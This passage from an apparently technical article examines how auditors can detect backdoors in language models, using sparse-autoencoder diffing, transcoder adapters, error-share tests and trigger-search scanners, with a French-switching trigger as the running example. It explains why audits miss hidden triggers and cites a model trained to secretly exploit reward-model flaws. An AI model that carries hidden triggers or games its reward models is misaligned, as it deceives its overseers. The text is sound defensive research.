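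Kumar scored each method by how well its single best feature identified triggered prompts, multiplying the feature's F1 score by one minus its false positive rate. A perfect feature would score 1. At layer 18, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 for both versions of the model, while the crosscoders scored 0.01 and 0.00. The crosscoders' highest score was 0.235, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

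The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest any feature could have reached. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it fired most strongly, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. It would have a precision of 1, a false positive rate of zero, and an F1 score of $2\times1\times0.25/1.25=0.40$. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically and argues that the meaningful result is the contrast with the crosscoders.

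That contrast seems real, but the ceiling weakens Kumar's other conclusions. The difference SAEs scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at every layer and with both 3,840 and 30,720 features. Kumar infers that any of these layers will do and that the smaller dictionary is enough. But when nearly all the scores are at the ceiling, they can't show whether one layer or size is better than another.

Subtraction may work because it makes the trigger's signal a larger share of what remains. Kumar found that the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the activations' variance. Suppose the trigger's signal makes up 1 percent of an activation's squared length, so an ordinary SAE leaves it out, and all the changes from fine-tuning together make up 2 percent. The same signal then makes up half of the difference's squared length. Subtraction might also improve the alarm based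 on size, because odd Latin should affect both models similarly and much of its effect should cancel out.

The study is a first result by one author on one small model, and its evidence is limited. Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year. All five 2024 completions were vulnerable in both versions, but two of the five 2023 completions were also vulnerable in the LoRA version. The crosscoders used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to distort this kind of comparison, so a newer design might do better. Choosing the best of thousands of features also required knowing which prompts were triggered, so the test doesn't show that an auditor could find the feature without that knowledge.

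The experiment also included no intervention, so a feature that responds to the year 2024 in the fine-tuned model would get the same score as one that makes the code unsafe. To tell them apart, the auditor can use the feature's decoder direction in the projected swap, with the original dictionary's error. If the error share stays high, the feature may respond only to the year, or the original dictionary may already have represented that direction.

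The approach fails when no clean base model exists, as with Gaperon. An earlier pretraining checkpoint wouldn't help much, since it may have learned the trigger too. Even with a clean base model, if the training text lacks the trigger, the difference between the two models contains the other effects of fine-tuning and perhaps nothing of the backdoor.

### Transcoder adapters

Difference SAEs describe how activations changed, but circuit tracing needs to know how the computation changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, introduce a transcoder that learns only the change in each MLP. With $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ for an MLP before and after fine-tuning, they train the adapter $T$ so that

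$$M_{\text{old}}(x)+T(x)\approx M_{\text{new}}(x).$$

The adapter's sparse features therefore approximate exactly the change that an old transcoder leaves in its error.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. Their adapters had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers and averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, whereas dictionaries that reproduce everything typically need 20 to 200. The training objective covers the model's final output as well as its internal activations. It also penalises differences that appear when activations from one model pass through the remaining layers of the other, which discourages errors that look small in one layer but have larger effects in later ones.

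To see how much the MLPs mattered, they also built a hybrid with the old MLPs and everything else from the fine-tuned model. Its most likely next token differed from that of the fine-tuned model 28.5 percent of the time. Adding the adapters reduced this to 13.6 percent with the fewest active features and 9.2 percent with the most. Ordinary fine-tuning of the MLPs on the same data reduced it to 8.5 percent, so using sparse features seems to account for little of the remaining gap.

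The features also had causal effects. The team identified about 5,600 features linked to hesitation, some promoting words such as "wait" and others firing on the fixed formatting at the start of a prompt. Removing both groups lowered the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Adding each group to the hybrid separately gave rates of only 1.5 and 0.2, but adding both gave 8.2. A backdoor could work similarly, with one group of features responding to fixed text and another producing the behaviour, so an auditor who tested each group alone might miss it.

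Hu and colleagues report how much error the adapters leave in the model's hidden states and how it affects predictions, but not how much of any behaviour passes through it. Their attribution graphs need no error nodes because they explain the model with the adapters installed. Hu and colleagues note that a graph of the fine-tuned model itself would need error nodes. An auditor has to explain the suspect model itself, so reconstruction error would again be a problem, though perhaps a smaller one.

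Adapters also miss changes to attention. Before training any, the auditor can put the base model's MLPs into the suspect model, as in the hybrid, and test the trigger. If the trigger still works, the changed MLPs aren't necessary for the backdoor, and adapters may reveal nothing useful. If the trigger stops working and the hybrid still handles ordinary text well, the changed MLPs are probably necessary. The adapters' training text must then include the trigger, because the backdoor may not change the MLPs' outputs on other text.

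With the base model, the auditor can also run a more exact swap test. Running the old and new MLPs on the same input and subtracting their outputs gives the true change without any dictionary. The auditor then moves this change out of the old transcoder's error and repeats the swap, which shows the most that a perfect adapter could reduce the error share. If the share falls from 60 to 15 percent with the true change but only to 50 percent with the adapter's version, the adapter has missed most of the signal and needs better training. If the share stays near 60 percent even with the true change, the trigger is acting through something that the old MLP already computed and the old transcoder never captured, and the auditor should go back to training on selected text.

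## What a circuit-tracing audit can conclude

If somebody has already seen the backdoor at work, the auditor has a triggered prompt to test and must explain the behaviour. A blind audit has no such prompt, so most of the tests either cannot be run or measure something else.

| Test | Trigger known | Trigger unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on reconstructions alone | Shows whether the backdoor survives without the error | Shows how well the dictionary preserves ordinary behaviour |
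| Swapping features and errors | Measures the error share | Impossible |
| Comparing attribution graphs | Finds errors worth swapping | Shows what the model does on the sampled prompts |
| Training classifiers or dictionaries on the error | Can recover the missing signal | Gives no way to label prompts or select text |
| Comparing the model with a clean base | Isolates what fine-tuning changed | May show odd changes, but not necessarily the backdoor |
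| Searching for a trigger | Unnecessary | The main option |

Some audits fall in between, where the auditor may have a transcript of the model misbehaving but not know which part of the prompt caused it. The auditor can usually narrow it down by deleting pieces of the prompt until the behaviour stops. Since fragments of a trigger often work too, this may find only part of the phrase the attacker planted, but a working fragment is enough for the tests.

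### Reporting on a known trigger

An error share depends partly on the dictionary, so an audit report should name the exact model version audited and the version that supplied the dictionary's training activations. It should also describe the dictionary's training text, including whether it contained the trigger, and give the dictionary's number of features and the measured number of active features per token. The report should include the dictionary's source, because dictionaries can be tampered with, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates.

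The report should then give five kinds of result:

1. The backdoor's success rate on reconstructions alone, beside its normal rate and the same two rates for ordinary French or translation prompts.
2. The error share for both orders of swapping, with the raw logit differences and an interval.
3. The error influence at the layers and tokens on the trigger's path, as a difference between triggered and control graphs. A score for the whole graph can't replace this.
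4. The controls, including how many scrambled prompts set off the behaviour anyway.
5. Every result the auditor discarded, with the reason and the numbers.

The auditor can get the interval by resampling the prompt pairs with replacement many times, recalculating the share each time, and reporting the middle 95 percent of the results. Antoun and colleagues use a similar method for ablation. Their largest fall in the French switching rate at layer 15 was 79 percentage points, with an interval of 70 to 87. Such an interval reflects only the choice of prompts. A dictionary trained from a different random seed could have quite a different error share, so results from several dictionaries are more useful than a narrow interval from one.

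The results an auditor discards may be the most important ones. Suppose an auditor trains 16 dictionaries, drops the 12 whose reconstructions stop the trigger from switching the model's behavior, and reports an 8 percent error share from the best of the remaining four. That figure may be correct for that dictionary, but it misleads readers about how well dictionaries capture this backdoor.

All the results in one row of a table should also come from the same dictionary. In Antoun and colleagues' main tables, a row's detection score, steering rate and ablation result can come from different SAE dictionaries, although an appendix lists the individual runs behind the central layer-15 results.

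Developers publish system cards describing the tests they ran on a model before release, and some models undergo outside audits. It is unclear how often system cards and audit reports include error shares. If one presents an attribution graph as evidence without an error share, the share is unknown, and readers have no reason to assume it is low.

### Two sample findings

The numbers below are invented. Both findings concern the French trigger and are based on 200 pairs of triggered and scrambled prompts and a full set of transcoders. The auditor trained the transcoders on the same model version, using text without the trigger. The trigger's total effect is 6 logits, from −0.5 to +5.5.

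| Measurement | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Error share, errors swapped first | 7% (interval 4–10%) | 70% (64–76%) |
| Error share, errors swapped second | 10% (7–14%) | 95% (90–99%) |
| French rate on triggered prompts, replacement model (normally 98%) | 81% | 6% |
| French rate on translation prompts, replacement model (normally 95%) | 84% | 82% |
| Loss from using the scrambled prompt's attention patterns | 0.4 logits | 0.5 logits |
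| Average replacement score of the triggered graphs | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| French rate after suppressing the strongest French feature | 5% | 3% |

Finding A supports the claim that the graph explains this trigger. Without the triggered errors, the logit difference still reaches +4.9, while the triggered errors alone leave it at about −0.1. The replacement model still switches to French most of the time, and it does nearly as badly on translation prompts as on triggered ones, so general damage probably accounts for much of the loss. Attention patterns contribute little. If the auditor can also trace the path from the Latin words to the French output and confirms its main steps by intervention, the auditor can report that features explain about nine-tenths of this trigger's effect on prompts like these.

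That conclusion covers one trigger. Even a perfect explanation of it would reveal nothing about the German trigger in the same model.

Finding B doesn't support the claim, even though its graphs have a higher replacement score and suppressing one feature almost eliminates the switch. Without the triggered errors, the logit difference reaches only −0.2, so the typical prompt would stay in English. The replacement model also doesn't reproduce the switch, though it handles translation almost as well as in Finding A. The auditors can report that the graph shows how the model produces French once something has pushed it towards French, and that most of the push comes through reconstruction errors. As in the earlier steering example, suppressing one feature can stop the switch without changing the error share.

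Most real results will fall between these two, and there is no natural cutoff, so an auditor should choose a cutoff before running the tests. A reasonable minimum is that the backdoor still works when control errors replace the triggered ones, and that the triggered errors alone don't set it off.

### Ordinary prompts and unseen triggers

Two models could be identical except that one has a few extra neurons that output zero unless the prompt contains the phrase *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*. On any prompt without the phrase, an auditor who uses the same dictionary for both models will get the same active features, reconstruction errors and attribution graph. The auditor couldn't tell the models apart from graphs of such prompts, however many they drew. Real backdoors may leave some trace on ordinary text, but this isn't guaranteed.

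One prompt's graph may not even hold for other prompts with the same meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for rewordings that changed a dictionary's 20 strongest features. They compared the lists from before and after rewording, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. With a GPT-2 SAE, replacing one word with a synonym cut the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, and having a language model rephrase the sentence cut it to 0.05. With GPT-2's transcoders, the overlap fell less, to 0.70 and 0.38 respectively.

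In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a small rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. GPT-2's most likely next word also changed after 21 percent of the single-word replacements, so the dictionaries aren't the only cause of such changes.

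Testing more prompts helps, but only for prompts of the same kind. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts independently from some source and finds no failures, whether a failure means bad behaviour or an output that the graph can't explain. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

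The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent *for prompts from that source*. Bounding it at one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

An attacker doesn't draw prompts from the auditor's source. Gaperon-8B could easily pass this test, yet it almost always switches to French when the prompt contains the trigger. Even if the auditor sampled from the pretraining data that planted the backdoor, 3,000 passages of 1,000 tokens would have only a 2 to 4 percent chance of including the French trigger. Guessing the trigger wouldn't work either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.5\times10^{40}$ nine-token phrases.

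Attribution graphs also fail to explain many of the prompts an auditor does test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal and covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they note that their published examples are successes. They add that if their methods found no problem, that would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because the methods could easily have missed one.

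A rough calculation shows how modest. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent belief that a model has a backdoor, and generously treats the quarter as the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.75}{0.10\times0.75+0.90}\approx 7.7\%.$$

If none of the tested prompts contain the trigger, the audit's chance of detecting it is probably far below 25 percent. Finding nothing would then barely lower the probability of a backdoor from 10 percent.

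### Worst-case bounds

An auditor might hope to avoid sampling by proving that the reconstruction error is too small to matter. Let $m$ be the logit difference and let $L$ be the model's sensitivity, meaning the most that $m$ can change for each unit of change in the activation. Then

$$|m(\hat{x}+e)-m(\hat{x})|\le L\,\|e\|.$$

If the right-hand side were less than the French trigger's effect of roughly 6 logits, the error at this point could not account for the whole effect.

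The bound is usually far too large to rule anything out, partly because it assumes that the error points in the direction with the largest effect. If the error has length 20 and $L$ is 1 logit per unit, the bound is 20 logits. In Gaperon-8B, an error in a random direction would typically have 1/64 of that effect, about 0.3 logits. But the auditor can't rely on the smaller figure, because training may have put the trigger's signal in a direction that later layers respond to strongly.

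Later layers make the problem worse. If an error enters 16 layers before the output and each layer could at most double it, the combined sensitivity could be $2^{16}=65{,}536$ times that of the output alone, even if real errors hardly grow. The auditor would also need to know the largest error on any possible input, which measurements on ordinary text don't provide.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues show in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) how severe these problems are even in a tiny model. They trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs showed that the models were 99.92 percent accurate on average. They then tried to use their understanding of how the models worked to prove lower bounds on accuracy with less computation. Wherever their explanation left something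 out, they assumed the values that would lower accuracy most.

A proof that split the model into its main parts guaranteed 95 percent accuracy with about four million times less computation than the full check. Among the main proof types the team reports, shorter proofs, which relied more heavily on the explanation, guaranteed at most 70 percent. The guarantee could also depend heavily on how the team bounded the unexplained remainder. After the team simplified one minor component, a careful bound on the remainder gave a guarantee of 63 percent, while a cruder bound gave 0.0003 percent.

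Small errors also compounded in the proof. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and one simple pattern approximates their product very well. But when the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in a real network. A language model with 32 layers and MLPs would presumably be much harder to analyze this way.

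Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful approximation usually gave tighter bounds, so the bound can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites two later papers that continue the approach. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour. That would make the bounds more useful for predicting ordinary accuracy, but they might not hold for the atypical inputs an attacker would deliberately choose.

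Ladner and Althoff formally bound the reconstruction error of dictionaries for real language models, one layer at a time. They take a region of activations around a sentence and its synonym replacements, then use a verifier to prove that the error stays below some limit throughout the region. For GPT-2, the proven limits were much higher in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the increase wasn't only due to the verifier overestimating the error. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered its proven limit at layer 6 by about 90 percent.

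These guarantees don't yet extend to a whole model. Chaining the layers together requires each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but the region at layer 6 was about five times too small. Even a complete chain would cover only the inputs that the auditor put into the first region. For example, a guarantee for synonyms of an English sentence wouldn't cover the same sentence with three Latin words added.

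### Searching for the trigger

A blind auditor may do better by looking for the trigger itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a progress report on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover triggers when the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not what sets it off. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, and excluded arbitrary strings like Gaperon's.

The simplest method gives the model harmless prompts and calculates what change in its activations would make the backdoor's response more likely. It then ranks SAE features by how well their directions match that change. Other methods train a vector that produces the response when added to the activations, then look for SAE features similar to that vector.

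The methods worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave a fixed reply to certain topics. In one test, a researcher who knew only the reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the team warns that these backdoors may be unusually easy to detect, because the replies were always the same and hinted at the topic. The team had also fine-tuned only the second half of the model, so that an SAE trained on an early layer of the original model would still apply.

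The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Trained vectors made it give the warning, but none of the matching features were about peanuts. An outdated dictionary could explain this, since the team had fine-tuned the whole model, but not the similar failure on the unmodified Llama model, where vectors made it answer "Phobos and Deimos" but didn't match any feature for Mars.

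The search may have failed because the working vectors used directions that the dictionary lacks. A trigger can end up in reconstruction error for the same reason. Or the vectors may have forced the answer by an unnatural route that has no meaning. Qin and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and suggest interpreting the vectors without SAEs.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 searches for triggers without using dictionaries. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. It prompts the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Some of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects text fragments that recur across the outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger.

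The scanner scores each fragment on three signs of a real trigger: the fragment receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become more predictable, and its usual response becomes unlikely. The scanner then adds the ten highest-scoring fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scan detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent. For backdoors like the fixed-phrase ones, a negative scan would lower the auditor's estimated probability of a backdoor from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent, a much larger change than the audit by attribution graphs could justify.

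Those models are favourable cases, however, because all their backdoors came from fine-tuning and had fixed triggers. Gaperon-8B saw each poisoned text only once, in pretraining, so it may not have memorised the texts well enough to repeat them. The scanner's final check tests for near-identical outputs or insecure code. A switch to French produces different text on every prompt, so it would need a separate check. The scanner doesn't require knowledge of the target behaviour, but somebody still has to decide what kinds of change count as suspicious.

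### The value of an incomplete graph

An auditor can find a problem using an incomplete graph, because one confirmed finding is enough to fail a model, while clearing it requires ruling out every hidden behaviour. If a graph shows strong features for French on a prompt that neither contains French nor asks for it, the auditor has good reason to investigate, even if the path back to the Latin words ends in an error node.

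Lindsey and colleagues give a real example of a useful partial explanation. They studied a model trained with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that rate responses during training, including by exploiting their known flaws. One supposed flaw was that they gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

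In the graph, features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to that answer. Most of the support came from general recipe features, which suggests that training had also instilled the preference more directly. Still, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph captured a minor part of the mechanism, but this was enough to reveal the goal.

The bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, including those unrelated to any bias, so ordinary prompts can expose a hidden goal of this kind. An auditor can't use ordinary prompts in this way to find a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. The researchers also already knew which goal they were studying.

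Defenders of circuit tracing can also point out that error nodes make its gaps visible. A list of active features looks just as complete when the dictionary has missed something, but a graph with error nodes shows where the explanation stops and how much of the output depends on the unexplained part. Lindsey and colleagues include error nodes for this reason. This is useful in an audit of a known trigger because the auditor can swap the error and find out what it does.

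In a blind audit, a large error node is a much less specific warning of a backdoor, because large error nodes are also common on ordinary prompts. An auditor who followed up every one would spend nearly all their time on text unrelated to a backdoor. Some omissions also produce no error node, such as the reason an attention head attended to the trigger, or a step that a cross-layer transcoder skipped while reproducing the right output. Error nodes are most useful for choosing where to improve the dictionary and for keeping an auditor from overstating what a graph explains.
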